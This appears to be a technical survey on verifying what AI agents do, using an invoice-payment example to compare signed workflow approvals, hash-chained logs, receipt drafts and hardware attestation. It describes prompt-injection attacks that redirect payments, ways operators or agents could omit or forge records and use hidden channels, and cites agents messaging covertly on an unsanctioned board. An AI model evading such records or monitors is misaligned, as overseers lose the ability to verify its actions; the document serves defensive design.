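A tool's supplier can at any time change the description the model reads. Suppose finance signs the invoice graph on Monday, and on Tuesday the supplier of read_order adds a sentence telling models to prefer the account number printed on the invoice. The tool's name and arguments stay the same, so an approval that only names the tool would let the run go ahead. If the approval contains a digest of the tool's definition, the enforcement point can compare it with a digest of the current definition and stop the run if they differ. If they match, it should give the model the same bytes it checked, because a dishonest supplier could send one description for the check and another for the model.

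Goswami's checksum covers the agent's system prompt, the name, description and parameters of every tool, and settings such as the model's name. If any of these change, the agent must register again, and the server then uses only the latest registration. Goswami suggests automating re-registration as part of releasing software, which is convenient but undermines the approval. A registered workflow refers to its agents by name and not by checksum, so a new tool description would take effect without anyone reviewing the workflow again. Signing the tool digests with the graph forces a new review whenever a tool's definition changes, even if the change only corrects a typo. Software could shorten these reviews by showing the approver only what has changed.

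A digest of the description doesn't cover the code behind it. By default, Goswami's checksum leaves the code out so that developers can update a tool without registering again. Developers can include a tool's source code, but the sample implementation reads only the source of the tool function. If read_order calls a shared library or a remote server, a change there doesn't alter the checksum. The model has a similar problem, because a company that rents access to a model can't hash the model's weights and can sign only its name.

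### Authenticated Workflows

Rajagopalan and Rao (2026), in *Authenticated Workflows*, sign every call instead of one plan. Every agent and every tool registers with a central service and has its own pair of keys. The caller sends

Invocation = (Args, Policy, MAC)

MAC = Sign(K, Args || Policy)

where Policy identifies the rules that apply, K is the caller's key and || joins the two parts. This may be shorthand, but a builder who copied the formula literally would get the ambiguity of the 1,840-euro example. The definition also allows K to be either a private key or a secret that both sides share. With a shared secret, the receiver could have produced the code itself, so only a private key can prove to an outsider who made the call.

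An enforcement point on the receiving side checks each call in three stages:

1. It verifies the signature with the caller's registered public key.
2. It retrieves the policy and checks that it is the one the signature covers, so that nobody can substitute a laxer policy.
3. It evaluates the policy: whether it permits the tool, whether the arguments are within the limits and whether the required earlier steps have finished.

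If several policies apply, for example one from the company and one from the owner of a database, the enforcement point permits only what all of them permit.

For the test on earlier steps, each tool signs its result when it finishes, and the runtime stores a signed statement of completion with the session. Rajagopalan and Rao call this statement an attestation, although it doesn't verify the hardware or which software ran. In one of their examples, the reporting tool requires the statement "analysis_done", and the email tool requires "report_done". In the invoice task, the payment tool would require a statement from step C. The approver has to choose that statement carefully, because "comparison_done" would be true even if the totals differed. C should sign a statement such as "totals_match", and only if the totals match.

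Rajagopalan and Rao trace the idea to authenticated system calls, a mid-2000s technique that Rajagopalan also worked on. A program makes a system call when it needs the operating system to open a file or send data. In the authenticated version, each call carried a policy and a cryptographic code computed from the policy and the call's arguments, and the operating system checked them before acting. The policy could list the calls allowed immediately before it, so a hijacked program that jumped ahead would fail the check. The corresponding list for the payment step would contain only C.

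*Authenticated Workflows* sets a looser requirement, that the earlier step finished at some point in the session. Other calls may come in between, and a completion statement alone doesn't stop a second payment. Rajagopalan and Rao handle repeated steps with an optional check that tracks the workflow's state.

This design stops the attack on the invoice that skips the comparison, because no statement from C would exist. The forged bank details could still get through. The agent would sign a call containing the attacker's account number, the signature would be valid, and C's signed statement that the totals matched would be true. The policy language can restrict an argument to certain values or patterns, but a rule such as Field(B, account) needs a value from an earlier result, so a builder would have to write a custom check for it. A companion paper, *Protecting Context and Prompts* (Rajagopalan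 and Rao, 2026), adds a tamper-evident session record and signed prompts that can be traced back to the user's request. These protect stored results against later changes but don't establish which result the account number came from.

The guarantees assume that nobody can forge a signature without the key, that the central services for registration, policies, logs and routing are trustworthy, and that the enforcement points work correctly and applications cannot bypass them or alter their memory.

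A bank will find it hard to accept the assumption about enforcement points when somebody else runs the server, because enforcement points normally run as a library inside the same process as the agent. Rajagopalan and Rao reply that the remote side checks each call for itself. This helps if the bank has its own enforcement point in front of the payment service. But an operator who holds C's private key can sign "totals_match" without comparing anything, and the bank's check will pass. The bank would have to run the comparison itself or have somebody independent run it.

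Rajagopalan and Rao tested the system on 174 cases and report that it caught every violation with no false positives. The cases are 18 variants of 11 attack patterns, run in different agent frameworks and configurations. This is good evidence that the software applies a given policy consistently across frameworks, but much weaker evidence that it would catch attacks the policy's author did not foresee. The cases were not random samples of real attacks. Even if they had been, and all 174 were independent, a result with no misses would be compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 1.7%, at 95% confidence. With only 18 independent cases, the limit would be about 15%.

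The claim of no false positives, meaning no legitimate requests blocked, is harder to assess because the paper classifies its cases by attack and doesn't report how many legitimate requests it included. Rajagopalan also works for MACAW Security, whose platform implements the design, so an independent test with policies written before the attacks would strengthen the evidence considerably. The reported delays are short, at about 0.1 milliseconds to produce or check a signature and less than one millisecond for a complete local check.

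### Agentic JWT

Goswami's proposal, Agentic JWT, builds on OAuth 2.0, the usual protocol for letting an application act for a user at another service. The proposal is an Internet-Draft, a working document and not an adopted standard. Its first version, dated 31 December 2025, expired on 4 July 2026. Goswami notes that a US patent application covers the mechanisms, so a company should look into that before building on them.

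The developer first registers the agent's checksum and a workflow, a sequence of steps in which some are required and some are approval gates. Before each step, a library in the agent's program requests a token from an authorisation server. The request contains the agent's current checksum, the next step and a list of the steps the agent has completed. If the checksum matches and no required step is missing, the server signs a token that should last about five minutes. The agent sends the token to the service that carries out the step, such as the bank.

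The design covers most of the items in the approval, but with gaps. Its glossary mentions a hash of the workflow, but the token's field list identifies the workflow only by name, so the bank can't tell from the token which version of the steps was registered. The token has a unique identifier to prevent replay, but the draft's step-by-step list of the service's checks omits looking it up. A bank that followed only that list could accept the same payment token twice within five minutes.

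The token also contains a hash of the completed steps, which Goswami shortens to 16 hexadecimal digits, or 64 bits. Someone who can choose the step names could find two sequences with the same hash after about 2³² attempts, which an ordinary computer can manage. There is no good reason to shorten the hash.

The larger weakness is that the agent's own program computes the checksum and reports the completed steps. If an injected instruction makes the model try to pay without the comparison, an unmodified library will not list C as completed, and the server will refuse the token. But a dishonest operator can add C to the list. The operator can also send the registered checksum for an agent that has since changed, because the checksum appears in every token. Rajagopalan and Rao's signed completion statements are stronger evidence if the operator doesn't hold the tools' keys.

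A registered workflow also can't contain the rules "pay only if the totals match" or "take the account from the purchase order", so the invoice graph would become just a list of steps.

### The zero-knowledge prototype

In both of these designs, the service that checks a request also sees it. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández want to let an agent show that its request satisfies a policy without revealing the private facts the policy depends on, such as a spending limit. They use a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces a verifier that a statement is true and reveals nothing else.

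In their model, the verifier sees

x = (agent, request digest, context digest, policy identifier, one-use number, time)

and the agent proves that it knows a secret belonging to that agent identifier, a request and a context with those digests, and private attributes that together satisfy the policy. Each part prevents a different reuse. Without the agent's identity, another agent could use the proof, and without the request digest, the proof could authorise an action that nobody had checked. If the context were missing, a proof made for a test environment might pass in a live one.

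The prototype implements only part of this. Its public statement contains the agent, a digest of the whole plan, the one-use number and the time, but no context digest or policy identifier. The policy is fixed in the circuit, the set of equations that the proof system checks, so changing the policy means compiling a new circuit. A gateway that still accepted proofs for the old circuit would keep applying the old rules. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández call the work a proof of concept and say it also lacks an independent audit of the circuit, complete security proofs, support for delegation between agents and any evidence that the agent executes the request it proved.

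A proof took 352 milliseconds to produce and 309 to verify, including software startup, on a circuit with 531 constraints (the individual equations). That is a surprisingly small number of constraints. According to the paper, the proof ties the plan to its SHA-256 digest, but computing SHA-256 inside such a circuit normally takes tens of thousands of constraints. The prototype probably computes the digest outside the circuit. If so, the proof is tied to a particular digest but doesn't show that the plan behind that digest satisfies the policy. A builder should check this before reusing the code.

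A signature seems sufficient for the invoice, since the bank has to see the amount and account anyway. A zero-knowledge proof would be useful if the bank had to verify that the payment matched a purchase order the company wanted to keep confidential.

| | Authenticated Workflows | Agentic JWT | Zero-knowledge prototype |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of steps | policies list the completions each step requires | named workflow with required steps | digest of the whole plan |
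| Evidence that earlier steps finished | statements signed by the tools | a list from the agent's program | none |
| Tools, model and prompt | a key for each tool | checksum from the agent's program | not covered |
| Protection against reuse | sequence numbers | token identifier and five-minute lifetime | one-use number and time window |

### A valid signature on a wrong graph

A signature shows only whose key approved the graph. If finance signs a graph that takes the account to pay from the invoice, the signature will verify, and so will every run that pays an attacker whose account is on the invoice. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández make the same point about their proofs, which can be valid for a policy that doesn't match what the organisation intended.

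Li, Chen and Li (2026), in *Protecting Shared Agent Workflows from Invalidation Attacks with Signed Trajectories*, tried to ensure that authentic records produce correct graphs. In the systems they study, agents upload traces of past runs to a shared server, which turns the traces into workflow graphs for other agents to follow. An attacker who controls the server can delete, add, change or reorder steps. In their experiments with maths, programming and fact-checking tasks, such changes lowered the agents' accuracy by up to 73 percentage points.

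Their defence has each agent sign its traces before uploading them. An agent that later downloads a workflow also fetches some of the signed traces behind it. It checks the signatures, then uses a language model and some fixed rules to assess whether each step agrees with what happened in those runs. The agent accepts a step only if a large enough share of the traces supports it. At a branch, it fetches traces only for the path it is about to take.

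The signatures reliably show whether the server has altered a trace, but the judgement about the workflow is much less reliable. On average, the method detected 79.97% of the invalid workflows and wrongly rejected about 15% of the valid ones. (Another table in the paper, for the same judging model, gives detection rates that average 77.5%.) The method did much better than the three others Li and colleagues compared it with, but missing one in five invalid workflows would be far too high an error rate for approving payments.

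Signatures don't help when a compromised agent signs a bad trace with its own valid key. Li and colleagues therefore assume that most agents are honest, and they have the server filter out traces that disagree with the others. They report a filtering accuracy of 92.78% on a test set in which 90% of the traces were valid. Accepting every trace would have scored 90%, slightly better than the filter's 89.37% on the programming tasks.

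A majority of honest agents can also be wrong. If many agents use the same model, and that model tends to skip the comparison because the totals usually match, most of the signed traces will support a workflow without step C. Similarly, a second person's signature on the invoice graph adds little if that person relies on the first signer, and more if they independently trace the account number back to its source.

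A signature remains mathematically valid even after someone finds a mistake in the signed graph, so the approver needs a way to revoke the approval. The enforcement point has to check for revocations at the start of the run and again before the payment step. A short expiry time limits the damage if the revocation arrives late.

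## Recording the steps that ran

The signed approval defines what the agent may do with invoice 2087. To find out what the agent did, the verifier needs records from the run, and who writes those records matters a great deal.

The component that makes the tool calls, either the interpreter or the enforcement point, should record the steps. If the model recorded them, an injected instruction could falsify the record as well as the run. In *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026), the runtime issues one signed receipt per tool call and keeps a ledger of the receipts. A checker then compares the model's answer with the ledger. An invented call has no receipt, and an omitted call has a receipt that the answer doesn't mention. This protects a user from an unreliable model, but it doesn't protect the bank from the operator, who controls the runtime.

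### What a step record contains

A record has to contain enough for the verifier to find the step in the approved graph and test its bindings. For the payment in step D, it could look like this:

| Field | Content for step D | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Run | digest of the signed approval | ties the record to one approval |
| Position | 5 | shows gaps |
| Step and attempt | D, first attempt | identifies the step in the graph |
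| Tool | pay, with a digest of its definition | shows whether the tool's description changed |
| Arguments | amount and account, or digests of them | shows what the agent sent |
| Sources | amount: total in record 1; account: account in record 3 | states the data flow |
| Predecessor | record 4 | states the control flow |
| Result | "paid", with a digest of the bank's receipt | supplies values for later steps |
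| Time | start and end, by the recorder's clock | helps investigators |

The record of each step needs separate fields for the sources of its arguments and the step that ran before it. For example, D runs after the comparison in C but takes its account from B. If a model wrote an argument, such as the text of the receipt email, the record also needs digests of the model's input and output.

Here is the trace of a run in which the first attempt to read the purchase order failed:

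| Record | Step | Predecessor | Sources of the arguments | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | start | invoice number: approval | total 1,840 |
| 2 | B, attempt 1 | 1 | invoice number: approval | failed |
| 3 | B, attempt 2 | 2 | invoice number: approval | total 1,840; supplier's account |
| 4 | C | 3 | totals: records 1 and 3 | match = true |
| 5 | D | 4 | amount: record 1; account: record 3 | bank's receipt |
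| 6 | E | 5 | address: approval; text: a model, from record 5 | sent |
| 7 | closing record | 6 | none | six steps, complete |

Digests keep confidential documents out of the trace, but they don't hide short values. Anyone can hash every plausible amount and look for a match, so the recorder should add a random value, called a salt, before hashing and give the salt only to the verifier. The recorder should also hash each field of a result separately, because with a single digest for the whole purchase order, the verifier would need the entire document to check one account number.

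Digests also let an operator erase old content and still verify the log. *aiAuthZ* (2026), an authorisation system that runs on a separate machine from the agent, allows this because its log's digests cover decisions and digests of content, not the stored content. After the erasure, though, an auditor can no longer recheck a binding that depended on the erased values.

### The hash chain

The recorder links the records so that nobody without its key can edit one unnoticed. Let r_i be the canonical encoding of record i, and h_0 the digest of the signed approval. Then

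h_i = H(h_(i−1) || r_i)

σ_i = Sign(K, h_i)

where K is the recorder's private key. Joining without a separator is safe here because h_(i−1) always has the same length. The verifier starts from the approval, recomputes each h_i and checks each signature.

Suppose someone can edit the stored trace but doesn't have K:

| Edit | What the verifier finds |
|---|---|
| Change the amount in record 5 to 18,400 | h_5 comes out different, so σ_5 fails |
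| Insert an invented comparison after record 4 | the new record has no valid signature, and every later digest changes |
| Swap records 4 and 5 | record 5 now follows h_3, so its signature fails |
| Remove the failed attempt in record 2 | the verifier computes H(h_1 \|\| r_3) instead of H(h_2 \|\| r_3), so σ_3 fails |

If records are signed separately but not linked, a deletion goes undetected because every remaining record still verifies. Linking the records without signing them isn't enough either, because anyone who can write to the file can recompute all its digests. The checking function in *aiAuthZ* reports the first break and whether it is a missing number, a wrong link or an altered record.

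### What an intact chain can hide

A chain can be intact and still give the bank a false account of the run.

The operator can delete records from the end of the sequence. Records 1 to 5 still verify without 6 and 7, because nothing in record 5 specifies how many records should follow. Farley (2026) notes in *Signed Decision Receipts for Machine-to-Machine Access Control* that the latest record is usually the one an operator would most like to hide.

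The operator can also keep a step out of the trace from the start. If its program makes the recorded payment and then calls the bank again without going through the recorder, the trace is intact but shows only one payment. An operator who holds K can rewrite the whole trace, for example by putting a different account into records 3 and 5 and re-signing records 3 to 7.

Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proves that no checking rule can make up for missing outside evidence. A run that complied with the policy can have the same records as a second run that differs only by a forbidden action the operator left out. A rule that uses only those records must give both runs the same verdict. "Compliant" would be wrong for the second run and "violation" would be wrong for the first, so the only correct verdict is that the evidence doesn't decide the matter. A violation can be easier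 to establish than compliance, because one authentic record of a forbidden action may be enough.

Zhao also cites *Hearsay*, a 2026 preprint in which a hash chain over an agent program's own log flagged none of 28 injected omissions and fabrications, while a log outside the program flagged all 28. The sample is small, but the result fits the proof, because the program hashes and signs whatever it records.

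### Closing records, counters and outside evidence

The simplest way to detect that the end of a trace is missing is to require a closing record, like record 7, that contains the number of steps and the outcome. The verifier treats a trace without one as incomplete. A crash can also leave a trace incomplete, so this isn't proof of fraud, but the bank should find out what happened before it accepts the run. The closing record protects against someone who can delete records but can't sign new ones. It doesn't protect against an operator with the key, who can sign a closing record after step 5.

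A counter that numbers the records in a run shows which ones are missing. A second counter that numbers the runs shows when a whole trace is missing, such as run 412 between 411 and 413. The operator must not be able to reset either counter, which may require hardware protection for the counters as well as for the recorder's key.

An append-only log run by another organisation helps against an operator who has the key. The recorder sends the log each new h_i and receives a signed, timestamped confirmation. Once the log contains h_5, the operator can't present a trace with a different payment in record 5 without contradicting the log. The operator can still rewrite anything not yet submitted, so the recorder should at least send h_4 before the payment is made. The confirmation also shows that the record existed by the stated time, which the recorder's own clock can't prove.

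Farley describes a working proof of concept that uses Rekor, a public log run by the Sigstore project. Farley warns that a commitment stored beside the records gives no protection, because whoever deletes the records can delete it too. An outside log also doesn't guarantee that everyone sees the same history. An issuer could keep two consistent chains and show one to the bank and the other to an auditor, so the bank and the auditor would need to compare what they received.

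The remaining remedy is for the tool to co-sign. In step D, the recorder sends the bank h_4 with the payment request, and the bank signs h_4 together with the amount, the account and the result. The operator can't forge this signature, and can't rewrite the comparison afterwards because h_4 depends on records 1 to 4. But the signature doesn't show that the comparison was done honestly, because the bank received only a digest.

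A second payment made outside the recorder would still be missing from the trace, so the verifier should also get the bank's own list of payments and check that each payment in either record appears in the other. An unmatched payment isn't always the agent's. In an example by Zhao, a signed log contains three emails while the mail gateway shows four from the same account. The agent or a person using the account could have sent the fourth, and the auditor can't tell which without another record. Giving the agent its own credentials at the bank would avoid this problem.

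### Execution Context Tokens

Nennemann (2026), in *Execution Context Tokens for Distributed Agentic Workflows*, proposes a format in which every step record names the steps it depended on. The proposal builds on the work of WIMSE, a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) that deals with how programs prove their identity to one another. An agent signs one token per task with its own identity key. The main fields are:

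- jti, a unique identifier for the token and its task
- par, the identifiers of the parent tasks
- exec_act, the kind of action, such as "process_payment"
- inp_hash and out_hash, optional digests of the task's input and output

In the invoice run, A and B would have no parents, C would list A and the successful attempt at B, and D could list A, B and C. Each retry gets its own identifier, so repeating B doesn't create a cycle.

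The receiver of a token makes 14 checks in a fixed order. It first examines the token type and algorithm, finds the public key and verifies the signature. Next, it checks whether the key has been revoked, whether the issuer and recipient are right, whether the times are acceptable and whether the required fields are present. It then checks the graph and, if everything passes, adds the token to the ledger if there is one. According to Nennemann, the signature check comes first because following a long chain of parents for an unsigned token would waste the receiver's resources. The order also keeps unsigned tokens out of the store where the receiver looks up the parents of later tokens.

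The graph check requires each token to have a new identifier, and any parents it lists must exist in the store. The tokens must not form a cycle, and no parent may be dated more than about 30 seconds after its child, a tolerance that allows for clock differences. Parents should also belong to the same organisation or a recognised partner. These rules check whether the tokens are consistent with each other, but not whether they match an approved graph. For example, a payment token with an empty parent list passes every rule as the start of a workflow. The verifier therefore has to compare the trace with the approved graph separately.

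The format is also too coarse to record bindings, because the par field doesn't show which parent supplied which argument and inp_hash covers the whole input. If D took the account from the invoice instead of the purchase order, its record could still list the same three parents. The format has no standard field for success or failure either. A builder could add these details in the extension field, but would then need to define their meaning.

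Checking a trace late is also a problem because tokens should expire after 5 to 15 minutes, and the procedure rejects expired ones. A bank that received the invoice trace overnight and applied the 14 checks literally would reject every token, so it would have to rely on a ledger that checked each token on arrival.

Nennemann acknowledges larger limits. The tokens are self-asserted, so a malicious agent can claim an action that never happened or give digests that don't match the data it processed. It can also leave out a parent to hide what influenced its output, and no mechanism can force it to declare them all. An agent can't cite a task that isn't in the store, but several agents working together could build a false history. As a safeguard, Nennemann recommends a ledger run by somebody independent of the agents, but the draft doesn't require one.

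The proposal is an individual draft with no formal standing at the IETF. Its only version, dated 25 February 2026, expired on 29 August 2026. By contrast, the WIMSE group adopted *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) and replaced it in September 2026 with its own draft, the *AI Identity Management System*. The newer draft requires tamper-evident audit records, but Zhao notes that its minimum fields don't include the arguments that determine an action's effect. A payment record could meet the minimum without showing which account received the money.

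### Current drafts for signed receipts

Several authors are working on smaller formats. Sahu's format records an action and its outcome (*Signed, Hash-Chained Action Receipts for AI Agents*, 2026). Farley's records the policy decision about an action. xkumakichi's records a single tool call with digests of its input and output (*Signed Execution Receipts for AI Agent Tool Calls (XAIP Receipts)*, 2026).

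| | Sahu | Farley | xkumakichi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject of the record | attempted action and outcome | policy decision | tool call and outcome |
| Link to the previous record | required | optional | none |
| Usual signer | enforcement point | service that evaluates the policy | agent, and optionally the caller |
| Input and output digests | no standard fields | optional | required |
| Printed expiry date | 17 February 2027 | 2 March 2027 | 3 January 2027 |

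Sahu computes each link from the exact bytes of the previous line, including its signature and any fields the verifier doesn't recognise. Two programs can then agree on the link without agreeing on a canonical encoding, although they still need one to check the signature. A record's signature doesn't cover its additional fields. The next record's link does, but the last record has no successor, so anyone could alter its additional fields undetected. A closing record without additional fields would solve this.

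Farley stresses that an "allow" decision doesn't show that the tool ran. In the invoice task, a decision receipt for D could exist even if the bank had been offline, so the verifier needs a second receipt, made after the call. The format also forbids raw tool arguments in receipts, so the recorder would have to use the optional digest to commit to the amount and account.

The co-signature in xkumakichi's format comes from the caller, the party that delegated the task, not from the tool. It can show that the user's system accepted the record, but neither signature proves that the bank received the payment. Under an earlier version of the format, some programs shortened digests to 64 bits, the same flaw as in Goswami's token. The current version forbids shortening them.

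None of the three has a standard field that links an argument to the step that supplied it, so each would need one added for the invoice graph. *Signed Authorization-Evidence Records for WIMSE-Authorized AI Agent Actions* (Munoz, 2026) instead commits to the bytes of the request that the agent sent after authorisation. For D, those bytes would include the amount and the account. The draft is marked to expire on 15 November 2026.

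By their printed dates, all four drafts were current in early October 2026. But they are individual proposals, not standards, and their authors can replace or abandon them. Sahu names seven other drafts for similar records. A builder would be better off first defining the fields the verifier needs, then treating any of these drafts as an export format.

### What in-toto offers

Software publishing has a more mature model, in-toto, which lets the recipient of a program check that the right people carried out each build step. The project owner signs a layout, which lists the steps, the keys that may sign for each, and rules about files. Each person or service that performs a step then signs a link, a record with digests of the step's input files (materials) and output files (products). According to in-toto's documentation, the verifier checks the layout's signature and expiry date, the signer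 and command for each step, and the file rules, and can also run additional inspections.

The rules connect the steps. In in-toto's *Layout Creation Example*, a step that updates the version number must start from the files that an earlier step downloaded. If the agent's recorder saved each value as a small file, the binding for the payment could have the same form:

MATCH total WITH PRODUCTS FROM A

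MATCH account WITH PRODUCTS FROM B

MATCH comparison WITH PRODUCTS FROM C

DISALLOW *

If D used the attacker's account number, its account file would have a different digest from B's product. The second rule wouldn't match the file, so the last rule would reject it. The last rule is essential because in-toto permits any file that no rule forbids.

Much of this can be used for agents too, including a plan signed in advance, a separate key for each step, and rules that compare one step's output with another's input. in-toto can also require several signers for one step and check that they report the same materials and products. For the invoice, the company and an independent service could both compare the totals, and the bank would accept the result only if their records agreed.

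Branches and retries are harder to express in a layout. The verifier expects a link for each step in the layout, but a correct invoice run contains either F or both D and E. A builder would need a different layout for each path, or another program to choose between them. The example's rule for C would also accept a file that contains "match = false", so an inspection would have to read the value.

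Reusing old records is more dangerous. in-toto doesn't tie a link directly to one supply chain, so that several chains can share a step. This saves work when two programs contain the same component, but with payments, the record of an old comparison could be accepted for a new invoice with the same totals. The approval digest in the step record prevents this.

in-toto also compares files bit for bit, which works for an account number but not for an email that a model composed from a receipt. And a software user can verify a package before installing it, whereas a payment may already have gone through by the time anyone checks the links.

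### Proof of Execution

Rhodes and Kang (2026), in *Proof of Execution*, designed a record specifically for agents that change things. They define an execution as

x = (C, T, R)

The contract C specifies who authorised the run, which capabilities the agent may use, which policy applies and for how long. The trace T is a signed, hash-linked graph of events. The replay context R contains what somebody would need to repeat the run, including versions of the planner and model, tool definitions, random seeds and captured inputs. During a replay, the program reads the saved tool results instead of calling the tools, so it wouldn't pay the invoice again.

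A component called the Gateway decides whether each action may go ahead, the Effector performs it and the Recorder writes the trace. A run counts as valid if its data are well formed and it satisfies five conditions, which the paper calls invariants:

1. The run starts with a signed permission under a contract that nobody has revoked and that hasn't expired.
2. Every action with an effect refers to an earlier Gateway decision that permits that capability.
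3. After a refusal, no later event in the same branch has an effect.
4. The hash chain is intact, the Recorder's signatures are valid and the event numbers increase.
5. The replay data match the digest in each event.

Rhodes and Kang prove that an attacker who produces a valid trace of a run that broke the rules must have forged a signature, found two inputs with the same digest, or exploited a failure in the deployment. They bound the attacker's chance of success by

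negligible cryptographic terms + ε_tc + ε_dep + ε_clock

where ε_tc is the probability that an effect is missing from the trace, ε_dep the probability that an input is undeclared, and ε_clock the probability that the Recorder's clock fails. They don't estimate these probabilities, which depend on how the system is run. The formula is useful mainly because it makes those dependencies explicit.

Their best practical idea is to give only the Effector the credentials needed to change anything, and to require the Recorder's signed acknowledgement before it acts. This reduces the risk that effects will be missing from the trace. If only the Effector can use the bank account, and the bank account is the only way to pay, no payment can happen without a prior record. A leaked credential breaks this guarantee. Recording first also means a crash can leave a record of a payment that never went through,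 so the trace needs another record with the bank's reply.

The contract is still not an approved graph, because its capabilities correspond to a list of permitted tools and the second invariant doesn't compare an argument with an earlier result. Both attacks on the invoice could produce a valid proof if the Gateway's policy let the agent pay without requiring that comparison or restricting the account. A builder would have to put those conditions in the policy.

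Rhodes and Kang tested a prototype on one machine, with 1,000 trials per measurement. The prototype added about 2.7 milliseconds per execution, which increased running time by 65.9% for a single short call and 4.4% for a batch of 50 parallel calls. A trace of eight events compressed to about 1.1 KB. The paper is inconsistent about whether that size includes captured inputs. One passage describes them as the largest part of it, but according to the results section, they are excluded and could add one or two orders of magnitude.

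In 10,000 trials of each type of attack, the prototype also rejected every trace with bypassed Gateway decisions or with altered, reordered or deleted events. It accepted every unmodified trace. Rhodes and Kang note that rejection follows by construction, so the large number of trials shows little more than that the code works. They didn't report a test in which an effect never reached the Recorder, the case their proof leaves to the deployment. Both work for AlphaBitCore, and an independent test of that case would be more informative than further trials with broken links.

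### Channels outside the tool calls

A recorder that logs every tool call can still miss information that moves by another route. Suppose the agent read a forged bank notice yesterday and saved the attacker's account number in its long-term memory. Today, the program adds that memory to the model's input without a tool call. If the model uses the number in D, the value has no source in today's trace. The binding would reject this payment because the account differs from the one in B. But if the memory influenced the wording of the email, the verifier might not detect this, because the email's binding is loose.

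Two tools can also share a temporary file. The invoice reader might write to a folder that the purchase order reader loads data from, so the invoice changes what B returns. The records would show two independent reads, and D's account would match B's result. A tool's own network connection can likewise bring in outside data or send out a confidential purchase order. Agents that run side by side can also communicate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board.

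Checking the trace cannot reveal an input that the recorder did not capture. Rhodes and Kang illustrate this with a constructed example in which a step reads a hidden value and every check on the declared data still passes. The builder has to close or record such hidden channels before the run.

For the invoice task, each run could start with an empty workspace and no long-term memory. If the agent needs memory, every read and write should be a step with its own record, and the approval should include a digest of the memory's contents at the start of the run. Each tool should have a separate folder and reach only the network addresses it needs, through a gateway that keeps its own log. The verifier can compare that log with the trace and investigate any connection that has no matching step. A shared cache should count as a channel between the agents that use it, even if it exists only to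 speed up downloads.

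## Attesting the software and hardware that made the record

Even if the trace for invoice 2087 contains all seven records and no hidden channel carried data past the recorder, the operator may have modified the recorder. A modified version could enter "match = true" for step C regardless of the totals. It would sign with the usual key, so every signature and hash-chain link would verify, and the bank could not tell which program had used the key.

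*Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (Sokolov, 2026) compares such a trace to an aircraft crew's logbook. A flight recorder is more credible because its manufacturer seals it and an independent investigator opens it. The closest equivalent for an agent is hardware that measures the recorder's software and signs the measurement with a key the operator can't extract. The bank then has to trust the recorder's code and the hardware, but it no longer relies on the operator to say which code ran.

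### From the challenge to the result

*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (RFC 9334), published by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues in 2023, is an informational document, not a standard, and doesn't prescribe any particular hardware or protocol. Besides the attester, verifier and relying party, it defines two roles that matter here. An endorser, usually the chip maker, vouches that a signing key belongs to a genuine chip. A reference-value provider supplies the measurements of known-good software.

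A common source of evidence is a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip that holds keys and a set of registers. Software can't write a value of its choice into these registers. It can only extend them:

PCR_new = H(PCR_old || measurement)

PCR stands for platform configuration register, and the measurement is a digest of the next component to load. If the firmware, the operating system and the recorder load in that order, the register contains

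H(H(H(0 || firmware) || system) || recorder)

A modified recorder, or the same components in another order, would give a different value. For the invoice, the procedure has five stages:

1. Challenge: the bank's verifier sends a nonce, a one-use number like the one in the signed approval.
2. Measurement: the server's registers already contain the digests of the software it has loaded since it started.
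3. Evidence: the TPM signs a digest of the registers together with the nonce. This signed statement is called a quote.
4. Appraisal: the verifier checks the signature, the chip maker's endorsement of the key and the nonce, and compares the registers with the reference values.
5. Result: the verifier signs its verdict, and the bank decides whether to accept the trace.

The reference values need as much care as the approved graph, because if the operator supplies them, it can register the modified recorder as the good one. Somebody the bank trusts should review the recorder's source code, build the program and publish its digest. They should repeat this for every update, and withdraw the old digest if that version had a flaw.

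A trusted execution environment works similarly, but the hardware measures only what loads into the isolated area. Intel SGX isolates part of a program, while Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP isolate a whole virtual machine, so the verifier also has to judge the operating system inside it.

Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung note in *AI Identity* (2026) that attestation identifies a running process but not what it will do next. The evidence therefore has to cover the trace as well.

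### Putting the trace and the graph into the evidence

If the evidence covered only the software, the operator could start the approved recorder, collect its evidence and send it with a trace that another program had written. To prevent this, the recorder gives the hardware a digest to sign along with the measurements. SGX has a field for such data, and TPM quotes have one called qualifying data. For the invoice run, the digest could be

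d = H("evidence", Encode(n, P, g, h_7))

Evidence = Sign(AK, Encode(measurements, d))

Here n is the nonce, P the recorder's public key, g the digest of the approved graph and h_7 the last digest in the trace's hash chain. AK is the attestation key, which never leaves the chip. The verifier knows n and g, recomputes h_7 from the seven records, and checks that it gets the same d. If someone altered an amount in record 5, h_7 changes and the check fails.

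The chain starts from the signed approval, so h_7 already depends on the graph. Listing g separately still helps an auditor who is allowed to know which graph applied but not to see the supplier's account number. P ties the signatures on the individual records to the measured recorder. The recorder should generate this key pair inside the protected area so that the operator never has a copy of the private key.

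Because h_7 doesn't exist until after the payment, a bank that wants evidence before it releases the money has to ask for a first piece covering h_4, which includes the comparison, and a second after the closing record.

Another weakness of a TPM is that it will sign any digest from software with permission to use the key. An administrator could start the approved software, log in and request a quote over the digest of a forged trace. The registers would still show the approved software unless the system also measured the login or the program that made the request. To prevent this, the builder has to reserve the key for the recorder and block later changes to that rule. In a trusted execution environment, the measured code supplies the digest itself, so the digest is more strongly tied to that code as long as the isolation holds.

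### Freshness and the gap in Veraison

Without a fresh challenge, the operator could collect evidence from the approved recorder on Monday, install the modified one on Tuesday and keep presenting Monday's evidence. The signature would be valid and the measurements would match. If the evidence contained h_7, the operator couldn't attach it to a new trace, but could still use it to present an old run as a recent one. And if the bank gives payment credentials to any server with valid evidence, the operator could use Monday's evidence to get credentials for a server running the modified recorder.

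RFC 9334 describes three ways to show that attestation evidence is recent: nonces, timestamps from synchronised clocks, and epoch identifiers, which are shared values that change at intervals. A nonce proves only that the hardware signed the evidence after the bank sent the nonce. If the bank sends it after the run is over, the run could be weeks old. To show that the recording also began after the nonce was sent, the bank can send it before the run and the recorder can write it into record 1.

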